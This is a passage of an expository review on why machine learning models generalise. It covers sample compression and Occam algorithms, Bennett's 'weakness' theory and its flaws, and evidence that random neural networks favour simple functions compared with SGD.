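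Irregular verbs also show a weakness of coverage as a measure of generality. Many of the most common verbs in ordinary text are irregular. A circuit that only maps "go" to its past tense, "went", may give the right output for thousands of training examples because the same word recurs. It has high coverage and a short description, but it has memorised a single fact. This can't happen in the modular addition task, where each pair is a separate training example.

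The size of a rule also depends on what the circuit is made of, so it is not always fixed. Parity has a short program, but a single OR of ANDs needs $2^{n-1}$ ANDs to compute it for $n$ inputs, one for each row of the truth table with output 1, which makes the circuit as long as a list of those rows. Similarly, if a network has too few layers or an unsuitable activation function, learning the rule may make it no simpler than memorising the list.

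### Why simple circuits are often not general

A simple circuit isn't necessarily general. In the modular addition task, a circuit that always outputs 0 takes only about 7 bits, but it is right for just 113 of the 12,769 pairs. On a dataset where 99% of the labels are 0, the same circuit, with the same length, would be right for 99% of the examples. We therefore can't infer a circuit's coverage from its length alone.

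There are also many circuits that are about as short as the right one. Consider the rules

$$a + kb \pmod{113}, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, 112$$

Addition is the rule with $k = 1$. Because 113 is prime, each of the other 112 rules agrees with addition only when $b = 0$, so each is right for 113 pairs, which is less than 1% of them. A learner that preferred short programs but ignored the data would have no good reason to choose addition over "add twice the second number".

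Limited space forces a circuit with high coverage to use a regularity in the data, but nothing comparable forces a circuit with a short description to get any answers right. The Occam bound links short descriptions to accuracy on new data only for functions that already fit the training examples, and almost all short programs don't fit them.

### From learning to compression

Computer scientists have proved several theorems that connect learning with compression. Whether these theorems show that a general circuit tends to be simple, without any assumption about rules, depends on what gets compressed.

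*Relating Data Compression and Learnability* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1986) defined a scheme in which a learner keeps only a few of its training examples and must reconstruct from them a function that labels the entire training set correctly. Floyd and Warmuth illustrate this with points on a plane that count as positive if they lie inside an unknown upright rectangle. The learner keeps only the top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost positive points and predicts with the smallest upright rectangle that contains them. This rectangle contains every positive training point, and it contains no negative ones because it lies inside the true rectangle. Four examples are enough, however large the training set is.

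Littlestone and Warmuth proved that a learner of this kind generalises. If it keeps $k$ of $m$ examples, the probability that its error on new data exceeds $\varepsilon$ is less than

$$\binom{m}{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{m-k}$$

The proof uses the discarded examples as a test. Any four given points determine a rectangle independently of the other 9,996, so a rectangle with a high error rate is very unlikely to label all 9,996 correctly. The bound multiplies this small probability by the binomial coefficient, about $4 \times 10^{14}$, to cover every way of choosing four points out of 10,000. With 99% probability, the error of the learned rectangle is below 0.4%.

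This theorem shows that compression implies learning, as the Occam bound does. Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether the converse holds, that is, whether every class of functions that some learner can learn has a compression scheme that keeps a limited number of examples. In *PAC* theory, a learner can learn a class if, given enough examples, it reaches any chosen level of accuracy with any chosen probability. The number of examples it needs must not depend on which function in the class is the true one or on how the inputs are distributed. For functions with two labels, this is possible exactly when the class has a finite VC dimension $d$.

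Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*, proved that the answer is yes for two labels. Their scheme works as follows:

1. However we weight the training examples by importance, a learner that sees a small number of them, roughly proportional to $d$, can find a function that is right on at least two thirds of the total weight.
2. By a theorem from game theory, there is then a mixture of such functions in which, for every single training example, at least two thirds of the mixture gives the right label.
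3. A short list of functions drawn from this mixture is enough for a majority vote to label every training example correctly.
4. The scheme keeps the few examples that produce each function on the list, along with a note of which examples belong together.

The number of examples kept doesn't depend on the size of the training set, but it can grow exponentially with $d$. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, reduce this to about $d^2 \log^2 d$, using a proof that they credit to an AI system. With the constants in their proof, though, the limit for $d = 10$ is still hundreds of billions of examples. They also cite a result by Pabbaraju that, when there are infinitely many possible labels, a class can be learnable even though the number of examples a scheme must keep grows without limit as the training set grows.

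### Why this is not a short program

These schemes compress the training labels into a few examples, but not the function itself, which may have no short program. With the 113 rules $a + kb$, one training example with $b \neq 0$ is enough to work out $k$, so the scheme needs to keep only that example. If the rules are replaced with 113 tables of random answers, chosen in advance, each training example has about a 37% chance of ruling out all 112 wrong tables. Among 3,831 examples there will practically always be one that does, so the scheme again needs to keep only one example. The labels are compressed equally well in both cases, although each random table takes 87,000 bits to write out.

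This is possible because the reconstructing side already has the list of tables. As Cai and colleagues note, a scheme is designed for one fixed class, so an agreed ordering of the functions in that class adds zero bits. A short program, by contrast, would have to include whatever it needs from the class.

The examples themselves can also hold any amount of information. Littlestone and Warmuth set no limit on the number of bits in each one, and they mention real numbers of arbitrarily high precision. To learn which numbers lie above an unknown threshold, for instance, the scheme can keep just the smallest example above the threshold, but that number may have a million digits.

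The reconstructed function also doesn't have to belong to the original class. In both general schemes it is a majority vote, which in Cai and colleagues' version can combine up to $(k+1)^d$ functions, where $k$ is the number of examples kept. The result might not be simple even if every function in the class were.

The schemes establish something closer to coverage than to simplicity. Four points determine the learned rectangle, which correctly labels the 9,996 others even though they contributed nothing to it. This coverage is a good reason to expect the rectangle to generalise, but a rule can have it without having a short description.

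### Learning algorithms that give short descriptions

*On the necessity of Occam algorithms* (Board and Pitt, 1992) comes closer to the claim about simplicity because its theorem is about the description of the learned function. An Occam algorithm quickly finds a small description of some function that fits the whole sample. Board and Pitt proved that, for many natural classes, if a fast *PAC* learner exists, so does an Occam algorithm.

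The class has to allow exceptions, meaning that if we change a function's output for a few inputs, the result must also be in the class. Decision trees and arbitrary programs meet this condition, but upright rectangles don't, since a rectangle with one point removed is no longer a rectangle.

*On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) sets out the proof and extends it to the more usual definition of an Occam algorithm. The construction runs the original learner on examples drawn at random from the training set, with the maximum error set to $\varepsilon$. The learner's output is then wrong on at most $\varepsilon m$ of the $m$ training examples. The construction finds those examples and adds them to the output as a list of exceptions, just as a grammar book lists irregular verbs after the rule for the past tense.

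A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the list of exceptions shorter, but the learner may run for longer and write a longer function. If the learner's running time grows no faster than $1/\varepsilon^k$, setting $\varepsilon = m^{-1/(k+1)}$ balances the two, so the list and the function each grow at most in proportion to $m^{k/(k+1)}$. With $k = 3$, for example, the list contains at most 1,000 exceptions for 10,000 training examples (10%) and at most about 31,600 for a million (about 3%).

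So "short" in this theorem means only that the description grows more slowly than the training set. The description may keep growing for ever, unlike the rule for modular addition, which stays at 200 bits however many pairs we add. Much of the description may also be a list of memorised answers.

The theorem limits the length of the learned function only because an algorithm can't write more than its running time allows. This limit is very loose for a neural network, because its uncompressed weights can take up far more space than the training labels.

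*The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* adds that Board and Pitt's result shows only that an Occam algorithm exists for such a class, not that it learns better than other PAC learners. A learner could therefore succeed on the same class without preferring short descriptions.

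## Weakness: the claim that generality works without simplicity

Michael Timothy Bennett argues that simplicity never causes generalisation. In his view, simplicity is a matter of form, or how a rule is written, while generalisation is a matter of function, or what the rule allows. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) says that short rules often generalise, but only because rules that forbid little tend to get short forms. Bennett concludes that a learner should pick the rule that forbids the least among those that fit the data. He called the property of forbidding little "weakness", then renamed it "freedom" in *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (Bennett, 2026) because people hated the old name.

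The forum post *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* similarly criticises Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that gives more weight to shorter programs, for using only a hypothesis's syntax and ignoring its claims about the world.

### Counting what a statement leaves open

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, starts from states, which are the different ways the world can be. A fact holds in some states and not in others. A vocabulary is a finite set of facts that a system can express, and a statement is any set of those facts that can all hold in the same state. A completion of a statement contains all of its facts and possibly more. The extension of a statement is the set of all its completions, including itself, and its weakness is the size of that set:

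$$w(l) = |\{\, y \in L : l \subseteq y \,\}|$$

where $L$ is the set of all statements.

Suppose the vocabulary has five facts and the world has two states. In state 1 only $a$ holds, and in state 2 only $b$, $c$, $d$ and $e$ hold. There are 17 statements: $\{a\}$, the 15 combinations of the other facts, and the empty statement, which asserts nothing. The only completion of $\{a\}$ is $\{a\}$ itself. The statement $\{b,c\}$ has four completions, because we can add $d$, $e$, both or neither. So $\{b,c\}$ is longer than $\{a\}$ but weaker.

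A task consists of a set of inputs $I$ and a set of correct outputs $O$. Each input is an incomplete description, such as a sum without its answer, and the possible outputs are its completions. A policy $\pi$ is a statement that restricts the outputs. It is correct for the task if it permits exactly the correct outputs:

$$E_I \cap E_\pi = O$$

Here $E_\pi$ is the extension of the policy, and $E_I$ contains every completion of every input. Learning means choosing a policy that is correct for some examples and hoping it is also correct for a larger task that includes them.

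### Why short statements are usually weak

In the five-fact vocabulary, $\{b,c,d,e\}$ has one completion, $\{b,c,d\}$ has two, $\{b,c\}$ has four and $\{b\}$ has eight. Dropping a fact shortens a statement and never makes it stronger, because every completion of the longer statement is also a completion of the shorter one. A shorter statement can therefore be stronger than a longer one only when the longer one does not contain it, as with $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c\}$. This explains much of the correlation between simplicity and weakness in any vocabulary.

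Bennett also explains the link between weakness and simplicity by limited space. If the vocabulary had a separate fact for every possible set of states, we could express any constraint as a single fact, and all constraints would be equally simple. But real bodies and computers have room for only a finite vocabulary. Engineers and natural selection favour small vocabularies that can still express versatile rules, so weak constraints end up with short forms. He argues this briefly and does not test it on real vocabularies.

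The argument requires weakness to be independent of form, but the five-fact example shows that it isn't. The statements $\{b\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ both hold only in state 2, so they exclude the same possibilities, yet $\{b\}$ has eight completions and $\{b,c\}$ has four. We can also add to the vocabulary three facts that hold exactly when $a$ does. The statement $\{a\}$ then has eight completions and is weaker than $\{b,c\}$, although the states haven't changed. Weakness therefore depends on the choice of language, as program length does.

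Bennett treats a long statement and a single fact that holds in the same states as having the same extension. His own definition rules this out, because each statement is one of its own completions. Bennett's 2026 proof that statements with equal extensions are identical relies on this point. Counting the states in which a statement holds would avoid the problem, but $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ would then tie.

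Bennett accepts that weakness can only be compared within one fixed vocabulary. Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024), in *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, identify an organism's vocabulary with its body and say that no two organisms share a vocabulary. This means we can't choose the vocabulary freely, but it makes weakness relative to a body.

### The theorem and its repair

Bennett claims to prove that choosing the weakest correct policy gives the best chance of generalising if all tasks are equally likely. All policies that are correct for the known examples permit the same outputs on the known inputs, so they can differ only on the other statements. Suppose there are $n$ of these, a policy permits $k$ of them, and the larger task is equally likely to require any subset. The policy then permits everything required with probability

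$$\frac{2^k}{2^n}$$

With $n = 10$, this is 1/8 for a policy that permits seven of the statements and 1/64 for one that permits four.

However, the formula counts a policy as successful if it permits all the required outputs, whereas the definition of a correct policy also requires it to permit no others. Under that definition, each policy is correct for exactly one set of outputs for any given set of inputs. The 17 statements in the example form $2^{17}$ possible sets of inputs, so $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ are each correct for 131,072 tasks. If all tasks are equally likely, weakness gives no advantage.

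In his doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Bennett (2025) credits Nora Belrose with pointing out that he had miscounted the tasks. He calls this "a significant error" and gives a new proof that treats tasks with the same correct outputs as one task. On that count, $\{a\}$ is correct for two tasks and $\{b,c\}$ for six, so the weaker statement does have an advantage.

Even then, the weakest policy is not always the best. A statement to which we can add any combination of three facts has eight completions and is correct for 20 different sets of outputs. A statement to which we can add any one of six mutually exclusive facts has only seven completions, but is correct for 65. The new proof does not account for this because it still uses $2^k$, a count that includes sets of outputs that no set of inputs could produce.

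Bennett defends the uniform distribution by saying that anything else would be "an unnecessary assumption". But there is more than one uniform distribution, and we can't choose between them on grounds of impartiality. Giving equal weight to every pair of inputs and outputs produces a tie between all the policies that fit, while giving equal weight to every set of correct outputs usually favours weak policies.

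A later theorem avoids the mismatch by asking only whether a policy is compatible with future demands. For each unseen input $c$, Bennett draws a non-empty set of required outputs at random, with all such sets equally likely and the draws independent. If there are $N$ possible outputs and the policy permits $a_c$ of them, the probability that it permits everything required is

$$\prod_c \frac{2^{a_c}-1}{2^N-1}$$

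With one unseen input and three possible outputs, this is 1/7 for a policy that permits one output, 3/7 for two and 1 for all three. The theorem is sound, and Bennett acknowledges that it doesn't penalise extra outputs. The best policy therefore permits every output on unseen inputs.

He also notes that a different distribution over demands can reverse the ranking. Suppose there are four unseen inputs with six possible outputs each. One policy permits two outputs on every input, which gives a weakness of $3^4 = 81$. Another permits all six on one input and one on each of the others, which gives a weakness of 63. The first is more likely to be compatible if demands are independent for each input. If instead every set of input–output pairs is equally likely, the second is twice as likely to be compatible, because it permits nine pairs and the first permits eight.

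None of this avoids the no-free-lunch theorem. A policy that permits both 0 and 1 on every unseen row of a Boolean function is compatible with every possible function, but it makes no prediction. A learner that must then pick an output for each row still does no better, on average, than guessing.

### The experiment on 8-bit strings

Bennett compared weak and short policies on binary addition and multiplication. Each example was a string of 8 bits, 4 for the input and 4 for the answer, so each operation had 16 correct strings. He removed the bit at one position from every string, and the policy had to restore it. In each trial, a program received a random selection of the 16 examples and computed the weakest and the shortest policies that fit them. A policy generalised if it reproduced exactly the 16 correct strings. He ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples given.

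| Operation | Examples given, out of 16 | Weakest policy generalised | Shortest policy generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The paper reports that the weakest policy generalised 1.1 to 5 times as often as the shortest (110–500% of its rate). Bennett later called this a 110–500% improvement, but the improvement was 10–400%. The fivefold figure comes from comparing 5% with 1%, which even with 256 trials is about a dozen successes against two or three. The results with 14 examples are more reliable, and in those the weakest policy succeeded two to three times as often as the shortest.

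The shortest policy was a weak baseline, though. With 14 of the 16 addition strings known, it succeeded 24% of the time, while tossing a coin for each of the two missing bits would succeed 25% of the time. Length here means the number of facts in a statement, so we can infer little from this result about short programs in an ordinary programming language.

The vocabulary must also have helped the weakest policy. If it could express every rule, the weakest policy that fits 14 examples would permit either bit in the two strings missing from the examples. That policy would never reproduce exactly the 16 correct strings, so a success rate of 68% is possible only if the vocabulary excludes such policies.

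Bennett also measured how many of the 16 correct strings each policy permitted, and the weakest policy did better on this too. But a policy that permits everything gets a perfect score, so the measure is biased towards weak policies. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment.

### What weakness means for a neural network

The 2023 experiment did not involve neural networks. Bennett suggests that a network's architecture determines its vocabulary, and that maximising weakness might induce grokking.

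Weakness seems unable to distinguish a rule from a memorised table in a network that classifies pictures. If we count only the label with the highest score, every network permits one label per picture. Each factor $2^{a_c}-1$ is then 1, so all networks have the same weakness. If we count every label with a probability above zero, the networks tie again, because the standard output layer gives every label some probability. Bennett recognises this second problem and says that researchers must decide what counts as permitted before they compare models.

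His own tests with neural networks use generators, for which several outputs can be right. He trains them with Explorative Modeling, in which the network produces $K$ candidate outputs for each training example and learns only from the closest one. One experiment had twelve possible outputs, all acceptable. Networks trained with a larger $K$ generally produced a wider range of outputs and so had greater weakness. When the mix of targets depended on the input, the chance that at least one of eight samples matched the target rose from 32% at $K=1$ to 71% at $K=8$. It then fell to 65% at $K=32$, although weakness was still rising.

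In another experiment, Bennett trained 48 networks on each of 30 artificial datasets in which a few of the twelve outputs were very common. He tested them on new data in which all twelve were equally common. Choosing a network by a score based mainly on weakness gave a match rate of 38.9%, compared with 31.7% when he chose by performance on held-out data distributed like the training set. The weakness-based score did better on 29 of the 30 datasets.

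Part of this advantage came from the set-up. The method had access to unlabelled inputs from the new data, and the change in frequencies favoured networks that produced many different outputs. It could also choose networks trained with a larger $K$. When Bennett compared only networks with the same $K$ and the same number of training steps, the average gain fell from 7.2 percentage points to 0.6. The results support keeping many outputs available when future data will require a wider mix of outputs, but they don't help with choosing the one correct label for a new picture.

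Bennett extends the argument about form and function to flat minima in *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (2026). A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, and networks at flat minima tend to generalise better. But rescaling the weights can make any minimum look about 100 times sharper without changing any predictions, so he concludes that flatness can't be the cause of better generalisation. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) cites a 2017 proof of the same point about rescaling, and argues that some functions simply have sharp minima.

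Rewriting a finished network can't change its accuracy if the outputs stay the same. But networks with identical outputs can diverge under further training, as the two parity networks illustrated. Simplicity of form could therefore affect generalisation by influencing training.

### Popper's general theories say more

Karl Popper's justification for preferring simplicity is almost the reverse of Bennett's. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper argued that scientists should value simple hypotheses because they give more information about the world and are easier to refute. Three points determine a circle, so a fourth observation can refute the claim that a planet's orbit is a circle. An ellipse takes five, so refuting the claim that the orbit is an ellipse requires a sixth. A circle is also a special kind of ellipse, so the claim that the orbit is a circle rules out more.

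Popper treated universality in the same way. "All heavenly bodies move in ellipses" applies to more cases than "all planets move in ellipses", so more observations could refute it. If both fit the evidence, Popper prefers the claim about all heavenly bodies, while Bennett's rule favours the one about planets because it forbids less. Popper also had a different aim from Bennett, who wants the policy most likely to survive. Popper wanted bold theories that tests could refute, and he held that a theory with more content is less probable.

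These two senses of "general" favour different policies in modular addition. The rule for addition modulo 113 gives one answer for each pair and rules out the other 112, so it is general in Popper's sense. A table that gives only the training answers and leaves all other pairs open is weaker, provided the vocabulary can express it. Both have the same coverage, but only the rule predicts answers for pairs outside the training set, so generalisation here requires a policy that rules out more than the weakest one does.

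Bennett's own examples mix the two senses. He gives "all things are blue crabs" as a statement that is simple but not weak, so a statement about all cases can be very strong. But he also credits the success of the Apperception Engine, a DeepMind program that infers rules from sequences, to its use of statements about all cases, which he says ensures that its hypotheses are weak.

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober linked generality to simplicity in another way in a 1994 paper, *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*. They used a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a family of hypotheses will predict new data from the same source. The score is

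$$\ln(\text{likelihood of the best-fitting member}) - k$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose ten experiments each depend on the strength of gravity. A unified theory uses one value for all ten, and a disunified one fits a separate value for each. The unified theory has the better score unless the nine extra values raise the log-likelihood by more than nine. It is more general because one number serves all the experiments, and simpler because it has fewer numbers to adjust.

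Extra parameters let a theory fit accidental features of the data, and the penalty corrects for that. This argument doesn't assume that the world is simple. Like the arguments from capacity, it applies to families of hypotheses, so it gives no reason to prefer one curve over another in the same family.

Akaike's formula also needs far more data than parameters, so it doesn't apply to the networks in the random-label experiment. The small Inception network has 1.65 million weights, so even a perfect fit to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels would score about −1.65 million. Guessing evenly among the ten labels has no adjustable parameters and scores about −115,000. The formula would therefore rank guessing above a network that classifies 86% of new pictures correctly.

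## Simplicity before training, and what gradient descent adds

A simplicity bias, unlike a generality bias, can exist before training starts. If most random settings of the weights compute simple functions, a network that fits the data will probably compute a simple function too, even if gradient descent doesn't favour simple functions. Researchers test this by drawing weights at random and recording which function each setting computes. Some also keep only the random networks that fit a training set, and compare their accuracy on new data with that of normally trained networks. If the two are equally accurate, gradient descent adds nothing beyond a fit to the training data.

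### From random weights to functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues call the link between weights and functions the parameter-function map. It takes each setting of the weights to the function that the network then computes. SGD moves from one setting to another, but accuracy on new data depends only on the function.The shares of weight space in their seven-input network, described earlier, are extremely unequal. They ranked the functions from most to least common and found that the function in place $r$ had a share of about

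$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}$$

This formula, which has no adjustable constants, predicts that about 1.1% of random networks compute the most common function and about 0.011% compute the hundredth most common. All the common functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. The curve hardly changed when the researchers drew the weights from a different distribution. Sampling finds only the most common functions, so the researchers had to infer that the curve continues down to the rarest ones.

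They also tested a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They set its weights at random 250 times and recorded how the network labelled the images each time. They then estimated the share of random weight settings that produce each labelling, using a Gaussian process, which approximates a very wide network. Labellings with larger shares were simpler, meaning that the boundaries between the two labels were less dense.

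### What the bound proves

The upper limit on a function's share given earlier, $P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$, comes from an idea in coding theory. Anyone with a description of the network could, in principle, calculate every function's share and then give short code strings to the common functions. A function with a share of $2^{-s}$ gets a string of about $s$ bits, so a share of 1% costs about seven bits. This string and the description of the network together make a program that produces the function. Therefore

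$$K(f) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{P(f)} + c$$

where $c$ is the length of the network's description and the decoder. Rearranging gives $P(f) \le 2^{-K(f)+c}$, which means that only functions with short programs can have large shares. In the version for experiments, $a$ and $b$ allow for the mismatch between $K$ and its stand-in $\tilde{K}$.

The argument works only if the network's description is short compared with the functions' descriptions. This is doubtful for 128-bit truth tables, because a program that describes a network and calculates its shares could easily be longer than 128 bits. The bound also holds for a network with no bias, because if all $2^{128}$ functions had equal shares, none would exceed it. Valle Pérez and colleagues accept that the theory doesn't prove that any network is biased, only what form a bias would take. The evidence for the bias comes from sampling.

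The bound requires only a simple map in which many inputs lead to the same output, so the argument isn't specific to neural networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same bound described how RNA sequences fold and how a financial model turns its inputs into option prices. This generality makes it less surprising that so many architectures show the bias.

To get from shares to accuracy, Valle Pérez and colleagues use them as the weights fixed in advance in a PAC-Bayes bound. Let $P(U)$ be the probability that a random network labels all $m$ training examples correctly. If training picks among the functions that fit in proportion to their shares, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average error $\varepsilon$ on new data satisfies

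$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

They applied this to 10,000 pictures from each of several datasets, with the ten classes merged into two groups of five. For a convolutional network, the limit was 13.4% on MNIST, where the real error was 2.3%, and 48.5% on CIFAR-10, where the real error was 32.0%. When they randomised more of the labels, $P(U)$ fell by many orders of magnitude, and the limit and the real error both rose.

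The MNIST limit implies that roughly one random network in $10^{620}$ labels all 10,000 pictures correctly, compared with one in $10^{3010}$ for an average random labelling. So the prior strongly favours the true labels, but no one could find a fitting network by drawing weights at random. The guarantee depends on SGD behaving like a random draw, which is an assumption of the bound and can't be proved from it.

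### Weakening the bias

Sampling shows that untrained networks favour simple functions, but it doesn't show that trained networks generalise for this reason. Earlier studies could hardly vary this bias, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible for generalisation. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the 2025 version of Mingard, Rees and colleagues' paper on Boolean functions, describes a way to weaken the bias.

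They used a tanh network, whose activation function is an S-shaped curve, with seven inputs and ten layers of 40 neurons. They drew the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_w$. When $\sigma_w$ is small, the network is in an ordered regime, where similar inputs become more alike from layer to layer. When $\sigma_w$ is large, it is in a chaotic regime, where each layer magnifies small differences, so flipping one input can change the answer unpredictably. Raising $\sigma_w$ from 1 to 8 weakened the tanh network's preference for simple functions but made almost no difference to a ReLU network.

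Even at $\sigma_w = 8$, the researchers estimate that the simplest functions had shares about $10^{25}$ times the average. This preference still wasn't large enough to outweigh the far greater number of complicated functions. About $2^K$ functions have complexity $K$. If each has a share proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. This is roughly what they found at $\sigma_w = 1$. If each share is instead proportional to $2^{-0.8K}$, the total for complexity $K$ grows as $2^{0.2K}$, so functions of complexity 120 are together about a million times as likely as those of complexity 20.

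To see the effect on generalisation, they trained the networks on 64 of the 128 rows of a truth table and tested them on the rest. A learner that picked uniformly at random among all the functions that fit the training rows did no better than guessing on the unseen rows, as the no-free-lunch theorem predicts. On simple targets, the network with $\sigma_w = 8$ made significantly more errors on the unseen rows than the one with $\sigma_w = 1$. Both did badly on very complicated targets. The network with $\sigma_w = 1$ usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the one with $\sigma_w = 8$ usually learned a more complicated one.

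With 100 training rows, the complexities of the two networks' solutions did not overlap. Among 10,000 samples, every solution from the network with $\sigma_w = 1$ had a complexity of about 70 or less, while every solution from the network with $\sigma_w = 8$ had a complexity of about 70 or more. Each Lempel–Ziv phrase counts for about seven units on this scale, so 70 corresponds to about ten phrases, a little fewer than parity's 13.

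One objection to this experiment is that $\sigma_w$ also sets SGD's starting weights, so it could affect generalisation by changing how training proceeds. Mingard and colleagues' second result helps to answer this. They used only the random networks and the data to predict what the trained networks would learn.

By Bayes' rule, if we draw random networks and keep those that fit a training set $S$, a function that fits has probability $P(f)/P(S)$, and every other function has probability zero. Averaged over training sets of $m$ examples, this is approximately

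$$\frac{P(f)\,(1-\varepsilon(f))^m}{\langle P(S)\rangle_m}$$

where $\varepsilon(f)$ is the fraction of all rows that $f$ gets wrong and $\langle P(S)\rangle_m$ is the average of $P(S)$ over those training sets. The factor $P(f)$ depends only on the network, and $(1-\varepsilon(f))^m$ depends only on the data. For example, a function that is wrong on one row in eight fits 32 independently drawn examples with a probability of about 1.4%, and 64 with a probability of about 0.02%.

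Calculating this for every function is impractical, so they grouped the functions by complexity. At each level they averaged the second factor over the five most accurate functions they could find, then multiplied the average by the probability that a random network has that complexity. They compared this prediction with 1,000 training runs for three targets and several sizes of training set. The prediction captured the main features of the distribution of learned complexities for both values of $\sigma_w$. Using the best function or the best fifty instead of the best five made little difference.

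The prediction uses no information about SGD, so the random networks alone explain most of the difference between the two values of $\sigma_w$. However, the comparison is fairly coarse because it considers only the complexity of the learned functions, and functions of equal complexity can differ in accuracy.

The evidence from images is less direct. Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images until they made no training errors. Accuracy on new images fell as $\sigma_w$ or the number of layers increased, and random networks with a larger $\sigma_w$ also produced more complicated labellings. When they randomised a quarter or half of the MNIST labels, the advantage of the networks more strongly biased towards simplicity shrank. The networks were too large for the researchers to calculate predicted distributions, so the argument relies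 on the resemblance to the Boolean case.

They could weaken the bias but not make it much stronger than usual. They claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all, and leave open why some generalise a few points better than others. They say SGD may add useful biases of its own, partly by learning features of the data.

### Does SGD choose like a random draw?

If SGD picked functions in proportion to their shares, the prior would explain everything and training would only find a solution efficiently. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on their Boolean network with a target of complexity 84, about as complicated as parity on their scale. For each function that fits the training rows, they compared how often training found it with its probability under a Gaussian process, used in place of random sampling. The two agreed closely, with some scatter, for Adam and a variant of SGD.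 Plain SGD failed to fit the training data on this task.

Mingard, Valle Pérez, Joar Skalse and Ard Louis made a larger comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021). According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, they found that the two sets of probabilities agreed to a first approximation for many datasets and architectures. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko object in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) that the argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks, which don't apply directly to real networks.

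When probabilities range over many powers of ten, two methods can also agree "to a first approximation" even though one finds a particular function ten times as often as the other. That difference matters if the function is the correct rule. A more direct test compares the accuracy of trained networks on new data with that of random networks that fit the training data.

### Guess and check

In 2022, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which states that weight settings that generalise well fill most of the part of weight space that fits the training data. Their simplest test, "Guess & Check", redraws all the weights at random until the network fits the training set, without using gradients or reinforcement. Scherlis and Belrose report in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) that this method generalised about as well as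 gradient descent, at least on the very simple tasks that Chiang and colleagues tried.

A simplicity bias explains why guess and check can work. If one random network in a million computes the true rule, guess and check needs at most a million draws on average to find a network that fits the training data. The learner has effectively chosen from a few million functions at most, all drawn without looking at the data. With 1,000 training examples, the reasoning behind the Occam bound limits the chosen network's error to about 2%, with 99% probability. Pakman and colleagues credit this argument to two 2024 papers, one by Yakir Berchenko and one by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues.

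They therefore treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. Random networks are already biased towards simple functions, whatever the task, but whether a setting of the weights generalises also depends on the new data.

Guess and check is practical only for tiny training sets. If randomly drawn networks were equally likely to give each label, about one in four billion would fit 32 examples with two labels, and one in $10^{600}$ would fit 600 examples with ten labels. Random networks fit real labels more often than random labels, but still far too rarely for guess and check to work with 600 examples.

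In 2024, Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein used guess and check on problems with two labels and at most 32 training examples. Pakman and colleagues report that the random networks found this way generalised worse than those trained with SGD. Increasing width improved generalisation with SGD but not with guess and check, while increasing depth worsened generalisation overall. Peleg and Hein argued that Chiang and colleagues had found no such difference between the two methods because of how they initialised their networks and normalised the loss.

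### Measuring volume without guessing

Physicists have methods for estimating how many states of a system have a given energy, even when such states are too rare to find by chance. The same methods can estimate the volume of weight settings with a given accuracy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied one of these methods to a small network classifying points arranged in a spiral. Most of the weight settings with no training errors, measured by volume, had very high accuracy on new points, and that accuracy rose with depth.

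Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this to several classification and regression tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. Entropy here means the logarithm of the volume. At low training loss, the typical networks were usually at least as accurate on new data as those from carefully tuned SGD. The published version (2026) reports that the advantage was larger in narrower networks and, in one task, faded at a width of 1,000.

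The same group studied grokking in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) and found an even larger advantage for typical networks. They compare the delay in generalisation to the way glass forms, when molten material cools too quickly for its atoms to arrange themselves before it sets. In their account, gradient descent similarly lowers the loss so fast that the network gets stuck in a memorised solution. An optimiser they built to move towards larger volumes removed the delay. On this evidence, the network that gradient descent finds can initially generalise worse than one chosen at random from those that fit the training data.

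Peleg and Hein found that networks trained with SGD outperform typical networks that fit the training data, while Yang and colleagues usually found the reverse. Pakman and colleagues suggested that training set size explains the disagreement, and tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 examples.

### Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko's experiment

They used networks in which every weight is $+1$ or $-1$, so the volume of a set of networks is the number of networks in it. Their base network has one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers, with a total of 75,958 weights, which gives $2^{75{,}958}$ networks, or about $10^{22{,}866}$. The task was to classify MNIST digits or the pictures of clothing in Fashion-MNIST, with an equal number of training pictures from each of the ten classes.

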